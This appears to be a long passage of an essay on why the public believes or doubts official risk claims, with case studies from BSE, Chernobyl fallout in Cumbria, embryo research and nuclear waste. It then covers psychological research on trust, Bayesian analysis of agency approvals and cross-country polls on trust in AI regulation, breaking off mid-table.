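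Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* uses long interviews with Lake District hill farmers to explain why they stopped believing the scientists. Besides being wrong, the scientists kept making confident predictions and never admitted that any had failed. Hill farmers live with uncertainty and could have coped with a scientist who said he didn't know. When the first deadline passed, scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs a little longer because the levels would surely drop. Those who followed this advice missed the selling period and lost their compensation.

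Officials also knew little about hill farming and didn't ask the farmers. They suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which is so scarce that a flock would have stripped it within days. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in to measure the effect. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to the open fell would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the results. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

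The farmers, meanwhile, saw science up close. One told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test one day, and that the man with the counter tried again and got the number down to three. A spokesman for the farmers' union said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

Many farmers came to believe that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast, rather than from Chernobyl. The worst contamination formed a crescent close to the site. In 1957, when Sellafield was called Windscale, a reactor fire there had spread caesium over much of the same ground, and the authorities had kept much about it secret. Scientists answered that the caesium on the fells bore the Chernobyl "fingerprint". Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material contains relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134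 was about ten to one in typical Sellafield waste and two to one in fresh fallout.

When interviewers asked farmers why they doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, many talked about the 1957 fire at Windscale, now Sellafield. They were explaining why they wouldn't take official institutions' word about isotopes, though the interviewers at first thought they had misunderstood the question. The farmers had also asked the ministry for pre-1986 measurements from the fell tops, but the documents it sent contained none. Scientists later conceded that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest included fallout from weapons tests and the Windscale fire. The farmers had been partly right, even though their suspicion went against their own interest, because long-standing contamination from Sellafield would have hurt lamb sales more than temporary contamination from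 Chernobyl.

Some farmers thought the authorities had known the truth all along, while others thought officials were ignorant and too arrogant to admit it. Wynne points out that the two theories contradict each other if taken literally, and argues that both served to defend the farmers' identity as skilled specialists. A simpler explanation is that farmers did not need to choose between the theories, because official statements would deserve little trust under either.

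Interviews after a disaster will turn up a lot of distrust. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that seemed to take Wynne's study as its model, called such results "consistent and hardly surprising". That is fair about general suspicion, but it doesn't explain why the same farmers came to trust some scientists and not others. Nisbet records that they thought well of the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, whose staff lived locally, spoke plainly and were open about uncertainty.

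Measurement also helped. From August 1986, monitors tested live sheep on the farms, and farmers helped with the testing and discussed the results with them. Farmers had resented the controls but gradually came to want to keep them, because a tested lamb was easier to sell. In 1997, farmers and other groups rejected many of the alternatives that independent scientists offered, and the testing continued.

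Scientists at the new Food Standards Agency estimated the dose a heavy eater of this lamb would receive, rather than considering only how much caesium the meat contained. The dose was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. After workshops with farmers and a 12-week public consultation, the agency lifted all the restrictions on 1 June 2012, 26 years after the start of a ban that was supposed to last three weeks. It received no complaints from consumers, though most of them may not have noticed the change. Nisbet worked on the 1997 talks and has some reason to describe the process favourably, but she also reports that the farmers' deep mistrust of central government never went away. What happened in Cumbria fits the psychologists' claim that people lose trust faster than they gain it.

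### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The dispute over embryo research began after Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. Doctors soon had spare embryos that scientists wanted to study. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should permit. Its 16 members couldn't agree on when a human life begins to count as a person's, so they turned to the more practical question of how people ought to treat an embryo. In July 1984 most of them recommended that a new authority should license research and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days should be a crime. Three members opposed research altogether.

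The 14-day limit had a basis in biology, but so did other limits. The primitive streak, a thickening along which the body begins to form, appears at about 15 days, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. Other experts had wanted a limit of about a week, when an embryo implants in the womb, or one a few days later than Warnock's, when the nervous system starts to develop. The committee admitted that development is continuous and that no one stage matters more than the others, but it thought the public needed a precise line. Warnock favoured a number of days partly because anyone could count them, without needing an embryologist's training to recognise a primitive streak.

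In February 1985 British MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned research on human embryos, and it failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Its failure gave scientists five years to make their case. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, which applied the 14-day limit before any law required it. Doctors argued that research would help infertile couples and families with inherited diseases. A few days before the Commons voted in April 1990, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos it had screened to avoid such diseases. MPs supported research by 364 to 193.

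The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made keeping an embryo past the limit a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The new licensing authority began work in 1991 and inspected the laboratories. The Act barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority.

People who believed that an embryo has full human rights from fertilisation didn't change their minds when MPs voted. They kept using Parliament to oppose embryo research, which suggests that they accepted the procedure more than the reasons. But no later discovery could embarrass the government as the ten patients did in 1996, because the 14-day limit didn't depend on a disputed fact. It was openly presented as a compromise between people who would never agree. Parliament widened the purposes of embryo research in 2001 and again in 2008, and kept the 14-day limit both times.

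The limit was also easy to obey, because for a quarter of a century nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Teams in Cambridge and New York first reached 12 or 13 days in 2016, and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to extend the limit has grown since, and in late 2024 the licensing authority itself proposed 28 days, which only Parliament can enact. The limit has survived mostly while nobody could cross it, so its survival is not yet much evidence of how people will behave when somebody can.

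### Nuclear waste

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and governments mostly plan to bury it. Experts broadly agree that deep burial is feasible, but public opposition starts when a government names a site.

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave any municipality chosen for a nuclear waste repository an absolute right to refuse it. Posiva, a company owned by the power producers, studied several sites and chose Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. The national radiation regulator published a favourable preliminary review before the municipal council voted. In January 2000 the council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7. Parliament ratified the decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3, and the government licensed construction in 2015.

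Sweden adopted the same approach after failing without it. In the 1980s protesters drove off crews who came to drill test holes. In 1992 the nuclear waste company, SKB, wrote to every Swedish municipality to ask whether it would take part in a study. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, agreed to be studied but voted against going further in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both times. People elsewhere could therefore see that agreeing to a study didn't commit them to a repository. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, as the site.

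Swedish experts also disagreed. SKB plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters, and some researchers argued that copper could corrode even in water without oxygen. Because of their evidence, an environmental court told the government in 2018 that SKB had not yet proved its case, although the radiation regulator was satisfied. SKB supplied more evidence. Östhammar's council approved the repository in 2020 by 38 votes to 7, and the government approved it in January 2022.

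In the United States, a 1982 law told the Department of Energy to study several possible sites for burying nuclear waste, and by 1986 the department had three finalists, in Nevada, Texas and Washington state. In December 1987 Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state that then had little influence in Congress. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". The governor could object, but Congress could overrule him by a simple majority in each house. Governor Kenny Guinn objected in April 2002, and by July both houses had overruled him.

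Nevada kept fighting in court. In 2004 federal judges struck down a rule requiring the repository to meet its radiation standard for only 10,000 years, because the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the greatest exposure might come much later. The government extended the period to a million years. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the project, and Congress soon stopped paying for it, after the country had spent around $15 billion. In 2015, too late to make much difference, staff at the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished their review and found that the design met most of the safety requirements.

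Eurajoki and Östhammar had a right to refuse, but they also had other reasons to agree, so the right alone may not explain their consent. Both already had nuclear plants and the jobs that came with them. Posiva lent Eurajoki money for an old people's home. SKB and its owners promised the two Swedish finalists up to 2 billion kronor between them, with three-quarters going to the one that didn't get the repository. At Yucca Mountain, officials in the surrounding county often supported the project while the state fought it. If the county had held the veto, the repository might exist, so the effect of a right to refuse also depends on who holds it.

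Americans have accepted a deep repository for nuclear waste in New Mexico, so national culture doesn't explain the opposition to Yucca Mountain. The New Mexico site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, has taken waste from nuclear weapons work since 1999. The nearby town of Carlsbad had wanted it, and the state helped regulate it.

### What the accepted decisions had in common

| | Uncertainty | Power to refuse | Who checked | Limit | Outcome |
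|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef to 1996 | Played down | Shoppers could stop buying | A ministry that also promoted farming | None that the public could check | Assurance collapsed |
| Sheep, 1986 | Denied at first | None for farmers | The same ministry | 1,000 becquerels per kilogram | Rejected, then partly repaired |
| Embryo research | Limit presented as a compromise | Parliament, after six years of argument | A new licensing authority | 14 days | Held for decades |
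| Finland and Sweden | Argued over in public | Host municipality | National regulator | Long-term safety standard | Approved |
| Yucca Mountain | Argued over in court | State veto that Congress could override | Independent regulator | 10,000 years, then a million | Abandoned in practice |

A clear limit didn't win public acceptance for the sheep controls or Yucca Mountain. Such a limit seems to help when people believe somebody will keep to it, and Nevadans had watched Congress change the rules for choosing a site halfway through the process. Yucca Mountain's regulator was also independent, competent and fairly open, but that didn't help much when the site had been chosen before the regulator's review.

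The evidence for admitting uncertainty is stronger. The two British failures both began with a confident claim that officials later had to withdraw, and in Cumbria the scientists who admitted what they didn't know did better with the same farmers. But we can't know what would have happened if a minister had said in 1989 that beef was probably safe but might not be. Sales could have collapsed seven years earlier than they did. The cases people remember are also a biased sample, because ministries issue many confident assurances that turn out to be true, and those don't lead to three-year judicial inquiries.

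The power to refuse mattered most where people had seen someone use it. Storuman's refusal made Östhammar's acceptance more believable, but when Nevada refused, its residents learned that their consent had never been required. Jasanoff describes public opposition to a risky technology as a breakdown in the process that persuades citizens the hazard is governable. On that reading, a refusal that officials respect is useful evidence that someone can still stop the technology.

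### Where the cases are poor guides to frontier AI

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on AI governance in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on the history of nuclear secrecy, gene splicing and the lie detector, which it treats as imperfect analogies. Its most encouraging example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in 1976 threatened to ban gene-splicing research unless a citizens' board could agree on safety rules. The board met twice a week through the autumn. The city ended up with stricter rules than the federal ones, and a biotechnology industry later thrived there.

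Cambridge could do this because the laboratories, and anything that leaked from them, were in Cambridge. A town can refuse a data centre, but if the company builds it elsewhere, the model trained there will be just as available to criminals. No community is in the position of Eurajoki, which bears most of the local risk and whose council has a binding veto. A national parliament could stand in for the council, but its refusal wouldn't bind other countries.

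The successful cases were also slow. In Finland, 14 years passed between the law that created the veto and the vote in parliament. Warnock's committee set its limit on embryo research 32 years before any laboratory came near it, so the public could debate the limit while the forbidden experiment was still impossible. By contrast, the American order of June 2026 gave officials 60 days to design a hacking test for models that already existed. A limit is much harder to present as a neutral compromise when a particular company is about to cross it.

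Frontier AI may have no equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a number that anyone with the records can check. But while a 14-day embryo is the same in 2026 as it was in 1990, developers keep learning to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model just under the threshold can do more each year.

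The sheep farmers could watch the man with the counter get two different readings, but citizens can't watch a classified AI test, and an attack on a hospital network may leave no sign of which model helped to plan it. Mistakes about AI are also harder to undo. The ministry could keep contaminated sheep out of the slaughterhouse, but it would have no control over Ilse's stolen copy.

Mad cow disease is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI. Officials had to speak before they had the evidence, about a harm that might take years to appear, while an export industry depended on what they said. Their ministry was responsible for both the industry and the safety of its product, much as the US Commerce Department now promotes American technology abroad and includes the centre that evaluates AI models. The British public eventually got a clear correction when doctors found ten young patients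 with the same unusual brain damage, but evidence that clear may never appear if a minister wrongly vouches for an AI model.

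## How a person decides whether to believe an official risk claim

Few people can test a frontier model themselves. When a minister says one is safe, most people therefore judge the claim by what they think of the minister and of the office that tested the model. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make such judgments, mainly about nuclear power, food and medicines. Their explanations differ, but several can be true of the same person.

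### Competence and shared values

Trust seems to matter most where people know least. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it. Trust correlated strongly with the risk and benefit ratings for hazards people knew little about, but not for those they knew well. Nearly everyone knows little about frontier AI, though they may know some relevant facts well. Ilse may have to take the minister's word about what the model can do, but she doesn't need to trust anybody about the state of her own hospital's network.

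The sample was small, and a correlation can't show that trust came first. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, acknowledge that the influence may run the other way. Somebody who already dislikes nuclear power may distrust the people who run it for that reason.

Researchers have proposed many qualities that earn trust, which Eiser and White reduce to three: knowing the subject, caring about the public, and being honest. People generally credit doctors with all three. They rate politicians and industry much lower, especially on care and honesty, so a company's technical skill won't make its reassurances much more believable.

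People can often tell whether an AI tester shares their concerns, even though few can judge how good she is at her job. In Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich's theory of salient value similarity, people trust those who seem to share the values that matter for the decision. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) linked this similarity to trust in those responsible for managing a technology. On this account, an official who talks mainly about staying ahead of China will convince some people and alienate others before she gets to the test results.

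Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher later proposed that advice about a risk affects people's behaviour through trust in the adviser's competence and trust in her motives. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2023), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested this with advisers who differed in the quality of their past advice and in how closely their values matched the participants' values. Both differences separately affected how much participants said they trusted an adviser and how much weight they gave her advice. The quality of past advice had a larger effect on that weight than on stated trust. Opinion polls measure stated trust, so they may understate how much people respond to an agency's record.

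A new testing office has no record, so people have to judge it by its apparent motives. Siegrist (2019), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, notes that other researchers have often questioned how important trust is, and argues that the form of trust people rely on in a given situation also matters. Trust in a new office probably depends on whether people think it shares their values, and its staff could lose that trust without making a technical mistake.

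### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people also judge an authority by how it treats them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. Their views of these authorities depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

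Abiri, drawing on Tyler, argues that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority treats them fairly, which includes giving reasons they can follow and showing that it is neutral, respectful and willing to listen. AI makes such reasons hard to give because the models are too complicated for most people, and often for experts, to understand, and because companies keep the details secret as commercial property. A government that classifies its tests adds another obstacle. Abiri thinks an authority that can't explain every output of an AI system can still publish what the system is meant to do and not do, and can write to people in plain language when a decision has serious consequences for them.

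Tyler's findings may not carry over well to frontier AI. Many of the Chicagoans he studied had dealt with a police officer or a judge, but almost nobody will deal with an AI tester, so people would have to judge the fairness of the testing from the news. Fair treatment is also a better reason to accept a ministry's right to decide than to accept its estimate of a risk, because a ministry can treat people fairly and still be wrong about a model.

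### Parties and admired figures

Many people follow their party instead of judging the claim themselves. Cohen (2003), in *Party over Policy*, asked American students to judge a welfare programme. When the description didn't mention a party, liberal students preferred a generous version and conservative students a strict one. When it said which party supported the programme, students sided with their own party, even if that meant backing a version they would otherwise have disliked. They believed they had judged the programme on its content.

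However, following a cue can be sensible. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated proposals to reform car insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias*, found that voters who knew little about the proposals but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters. These voters understood the industry's interests well enough to learn something from its position.

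An admired scientist or broadcaster can serve the same purpose, and so can a friend. In surveys about mobile phones and contaminated land, Eiser and White found high trust in family and friends as sources on risk. Yet people in the phone survey thought, on average, that they knew more about the risks than those friends did. Eiser and White suspect that people were instead saying whether they trust their friends in general. Admiration probably spreads similarly to subjects outside a person's expertise, which makes a famous name a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

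How much people can learn from a cue depends on whether its source would ever disagree with the government. If a party supports everything its own president does, its support gives its voters no information about any single decision. If the party's senators opposed a decision, their voters would have some reason to reconsider it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 hazards by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings largely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, which was low for nuclear power.

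The other participants cared about more than deaths. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two groups of qualities that shape how people see a hazard. The first, which he called dread, includes a lack of control, possible catastrophe, and harm to people who don't get the benefits. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when people can't see the hazard, science understands it poorly, or its effects take years to appear. Nuclear power rated high on both.

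Frontier AI probably rates high on both as well. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, who answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average agreement that AI may harm them personally was 4.39, compared with 4.94 for harm to people in the United States and 5.07 for harm to future generations. Average agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction was 3.86, just below the middle of the scale. The survey didn't measure dread as Slovic defined it, but people seem to worry more about others and the future than about themselves.

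An official who responds to dread with a low estimate of expected deaths addresses only part of it. The estimate covers how likely the harm is, but many people are objecting that they have no control over it or that someone else gets the profit. Both are reasonable considerations when deciding how much risk to tolerate. Giving extra weight to a danger because nobody understands it yet isn't obviously a mistake either, though it is easier to attribute to ignorance.

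### What a reassurance is worth

Suppose that a person has settled all this and wants to know how far an official "safe" should change his mind. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the answer:

P(safe | "safe") = P("safe" | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P("safe" | safe) × P(safe) + P("safe" | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the chance that the model is safe given that the agency has called it safe.

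As an illustration with invented figures, take Ilse's neighbour, who thinks a new model is 70% likely to be safe. Agency A says "safe" for 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If it calls this one safe, his belief should rise to

0.95 × 0.70 ÷ (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.665 ÷ 0.725, or about 92%.

Agency B says "safe" for 98% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. Its "safe" should raise his belief only to

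0.98 × 0.70 ÷ (0.98 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.686 ÷ 0.956, or about 72%.

If Agency B said "unsafe", by contrast, his belief should fall to 0.014 ÷ 0.044, or about 32%.

Agency B recognises safe models slightly better than Agency A does, but its approval is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because it would probably approve an unsafe model too. A reassurance is informative only if the agency would sometimes refuse to give it, and would refuse more often for unsafe models. If an agency refused one model in five at random, neither its approvals nor its refusals would give the neighbour a reason to change his mind.

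In practice he won't know which kind of agency he is dealing with. Suppose he thinks A and B are equally likely, and then finds out whether one of the agency's verdicts was right. The table shows what the same rule gives for each possible result.

| Agency's verdict | The model was in fact | Chance of this verdict from A | Chance of this verdict from B | New belief that the agency is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
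| Unsafe | Unsafe | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 5% | 2% | 71% |
| Safe | Safe | 95% | 98% | 49% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 20% | 90% | 18% |

A correct reassurance doesn't improve the agency's reputation, because a lax agency would have given it too. Ten in a row would lower the neighbour's belief that he is dealing with A to about 42%. A false alarm would raise that belief, because with these figures the stricter agency gives false alarms more often. Different figures could reverse that result.

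Eiser and White found something similar in an experiment. They asked participants how different events at a nuclear power station would change their trust in its managers. The managers had either recognised a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly found nothing wrong, and had either told the public or kept quiet. In one false alarm, they shut the plant down and warned residents, but the only fault turned out to be in the warning system. Reporting a false alarm raised trust even more than reporting a real danger did. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted the mistake, even though the mistake had let toxic material escape. Overall, correct judgements had no statistically significant advantage over incorrect ones in their effect on trust.

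They call these results preliminary. Their participants read about single events, and people would presumably tire of an agency that kept raising false alarms. If false alarms earn trust, officials also have an incentive to refuse a few harmless models to look strict. An honest agency should resist this incentive, because such refusals hurt people who would have benefited from the models.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

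In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust takes a long time to build and that a single mishap can destroy it. He and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about a nuclear plant, some good and some bad, and asked how each would affect their trust in the managers. Eiser and White reanalyzed the data and found that, on a scale from −7 to +7, the bad statements lowered trust by an average of 4.73 and the good ones raised it by an average of 3.07.

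Bayes' rule alone can produce some asymmetry between how much failures lower trust and how much successes raise it. The neighbour was only following that rule when a missed danger reduced his confidence from 50% to 18% and a correct approval left it almost unchanged. Slovic himself asked how many positive events there are in a single day of a plant's safe operation. Well-run and badly run plants both have mostly quiet days, so a quiet day is weak evidence of how well a plant is run.

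Of the good statements, the one that said a local board had the authority to close the plant raised trust most, more than those about employee training and public tours. This fits the experience of Eurajoki, where the council held a veto over the nuclear waste repository.

Later studies suggest that much of the remaining asymmetry came from what people already thought of nuclear power. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted the nuclear industry had less trust than others after both bad and good news, and found the bad news more informative. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food. Bad events had more effect than good ones overall, but people with clear opinions, for or against, mostly interpreted events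 to fit those opinions. The asymmetry persisted among people in the middle.

White and Eiser tested the same events in an industry that people disliked less. Participants imagined six good and six bad events in either nuclear power or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news affected trust more in the nuclear industry, but good news affected it more in the pharmaceutical industry. They found a similar result with food additives, where good news had more effect when the additive was a vitamin.

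Real events also do less damage than Slovic's account implies. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. Trust can recover quickly too. According to *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, British trust in the people managing biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad news, and then rose sharply by 2002. Still, Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found results consistent with the asymmetry in an experiment in which 393 student nurses read about the management of risks at work.

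Interpreting news to fit one's existing opinion is often bias, but it can be reasonable. Someone who has good grounds for thinking an agency lax should learn less from its approvals than someone who thinks it strict. The experiments can't distinguish bias from reasonable interpretation, because they don't establish whether the participants had good grounds for their opinions.

In Poortinga and Pidgeon's study, bad news still counted more than good news among people with no firm opinion. This exception matters more than the general finding for an AI testing office, because many people have probably never heard of their country's office and have no firm opinion of it. An early concealed mistake could therefore do lasting harm to trust in the office. In Eiser and White's study, participants lost some trust in doctors generally when a doctor wrongly told a patient that there was nothing to worry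 about. A bad approval by one AI office might similarly reduce trust in others that had nothing to do with it.

White and Eiser also found that a good policy raised trust in a nuclear plant's managers about twice as much as a good event did (1.69 against 0.83 on a scale that went up to 3), presumably because people saw that a policy would keep constraining the managers. An AI office might therefore earn more trust by adopting a standing rule to publish every refusal than by publicizing a single refusal.

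### Critical trust and trustworthiness

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, asked people in Britain about the government's handling of five risks: climate change, mobile phone radiation, radioactive waste, GM food and genetic testing. The answers varied along two dimensions. One was general trust, which combined views on competence, care, fairness and openness, and the other was scepticism about how officials make risk policy and carry it out. Most research in this area treats trust as a single quantity.

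A person can be high on both trust and scepticism. Poortinga and Pidgeon call this combination critical trust, in which people rely on an institution but keep questioning it. Someone with critical trust may accept the testing office's verdict on a model and still want to know who paid for the tests. She can look like an opponent in a survey that asks only about scepticism, or credulous in one that asks only about trust. Officials who try to win her trust by removing her scepticism misunderstand her, because she already trusts the office.

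*Social Divisions of Trust* (Taylor-Gooby, 2006) showed, however, that in Britain's *GM Nation?* debate, scepticism undermined trust among some social groups and coexisted with it among others. A government therefore can't assume that all its critics are constructive.

Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the common view that low public trust is a deficit to be repaired. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against making higher trust the goal in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, because more trust is no improvement if people place it in institutions that don't deserve it. She argued that institutions should instead try to be trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable, and give people the means to judge whether they are. She doubted that openness alone would achieve this, since an institution can publish a great deal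 and still mislead.

The invented agencies show what is wrong with aiming at trust. Suppose Agency B hires an excellent press office, which persuades Ilse's neighbour that the agency is as strict as Agency A. When B next declares a model safe, he will be 92% sure that it is. But if 70% of the models submitted are safe, only 72% of those B approves will be. He will therefore expect about 8 unsafe models in every 100 approvals, when there will be 28. The campaign will have raised his trust in B and led him to underestimate his risk.

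O'Neill's advice is harder to follow for frontier AI than for hospitals or schools. An outsider can eventually compare a hospital's promises with its patients' results. An AI office could publish how many models it has refused and why, but outsiders would struggle to check how many dangerous ones it has missed, especially if the tests are classified. Even a trustworthy institution may not gain trust, though O'Neill would presumably reply that this is still better than gaining trust without deserving it.

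### Trust, perceived risk and AI policy

Research on AI itself mostly measures support for policies rather than belief in official claims. In the survey that Bullock and colleagues used, Americans' average support for slowing AI development and for banning its most advanced forms was between 4.7 and 4.8 each on a seven-point scale. Respondents also rated their trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems. Trust in governments averaged 3.09 out of 7, a little below trust in companies at 3.42.

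Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk was the best predictor of support for both slowing AI and banning advanced systems. Among people alike in trust, background and political orientation, those who were one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) more worried supported slowing AI by 0.49 standard deviations more and a ban by 0.59 more. Background alone explained 6 to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

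People who trusted AI systems more were less willing to slow or ban them. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of a slowdown, but not clearly more or less supportive of bans after controlling for perceived risk. People who trusted government more were more supportive of both a slowdown and bans.

The finding about government is more fragile than it sounds. On the one question directly about trust in governments, people with more trust tended to be less keen to slow AI down (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies. The relationship became positive only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and AI systems, and even then it was small (0.09 before they took perceived risk into account, 0.08 after). Their main measure of trust in government gave larger figures, but two of its three questions were about whether governments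 have the power to regulate AI, which people could believe without trusting what officials say.

These are all correlations from a single survey, so they can't show what causes what. Fear of AI may make people want to slow it down, but people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as its effect on their jobs, may also be quicker to call it dangerous. Bullock and colleagues call for experiments.

Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that framing AI automation as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This is evidence that information can change what people want from the government, but it concerns jobs rather than safety. Pande and Taeihagh (2024) found that acceptance of autonomous systems in Singapore correlates with perceived risk and with trust in the government's ability to regulate.

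Political orientation hardly mattered in the American survey. Liberals and conservatives were about equally willing to slow AI down. Conservatives were slightly more willing to ban advanced systems, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for perceived risk. People answered in the summer of 2023, before most of them had heard either party take a firm position on frontier AI. Cohen's students readily adopted their party's position when told what it was, so the lack of a divide in 2023 is weak evidence that there will be none later.

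Researchers could test whether people judge AI offices as Bayes' rule suggests. They would tell one randomly chosen group that an office had approved all 20 models it tested, and tell another that it had approved 17 and refused 3. Both groups would then read the same approval of a new model. If people are looking for an office willing to refuse, the second group should be more willing to believe the approval. They should also vary which party is in power, to see whether a record of refusals can persuade people who didn't vote for the government.

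## What cross-country surveys show

Most of the psychological experiments on trust used British, Swiss or American volunteers, and few were about AI. Pollsters have asked about AI in dozens of countries, but their questions are much simpler.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, gives the results by country. On average, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore had the highest figure (81%), followed by Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%). The United States had the lowest (31%), just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%).

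The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a similar question in 25 countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much people trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country to regulate AI effectively. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, mostly by phone or face to face, and 3,605 Americans from 24 to 30 March. It counted people as trusting if they had "a lot of" or "some" trust.

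Across the 25 countries, the median for trust in one's own country was 55%, with each country counted equally regardless of population. Indians trusted their own country most (89%) and Greeks least (22%). Median trust was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Even within the EU, trust in it ranged from about seven in ten Germans to about four in ten Greeks.

People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI mostly follows their opinion of that power, and very few of them can have compared American and European AI rules. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those who didn't. Trust also varied with party preference. In Germany, 43% of people who viewed the far-right party AfD favourably trusted the EU to regulate AI, against 78% of those who viewed the party unfavourably.

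Trust in one's own country to regulate AI has a similar problem, because it varies with party support and feelings about the technology. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. In the United States, 54% of Republicans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats (counting people who lean towards each party). In Greece, 51% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were more concerned.

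Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it, including 71% who had a lot of trust. They can't all have been judging India's AI policy. Most were presumably expressing confidence in India or its government, which doesn't show how they would react to a minister's reasons for approving a particular model.

The largest of the 2025 surveys, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. The results that Stanford HAI reports are about AI at work, which 53% of people said they trusted. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they used AI regularly, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. These figures shouldn't be used as a measure of trust in government, because someone can rely on a chatbot every day and still have no confidence in the ministry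 responsible for it.

### Why American trust was both 31% and 44%

In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, 13 points more than the share who trusted their government in the Ipsos survey. A change of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap, because Pew asked its question in a single week during the two weeks of the Ipsos survey.

However, Ipsos asked about the government, whereas Pew asked about the country, which a Democrat might take to include the courts, the states and the next president. "Responsibly" also differs from "effectively", since someone could believe that the Trump administration is able to control AI companies but doubt that it would do so carefully. "Some trust" is also a low threshold.

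The samples differed too. Pew recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random, while Ipsos relies on people who have joined online panels. Too many Democrats in the Ipsos sample would lower its figure, but not by enough to explain the gap, since even a sample made up entirely of people who lean Democratic would have given 36% on Pew's question. The wording therefore probably explains a good part of the gap. Researchers could check by randomly assigning each person in a single sample one of the two questions.

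The American discrepancy isn't even a large one. The two surveys have 21 countries in common, and some of the differences are startling.

| | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 61% | 33% |
| Mexico | 67% | 50% |
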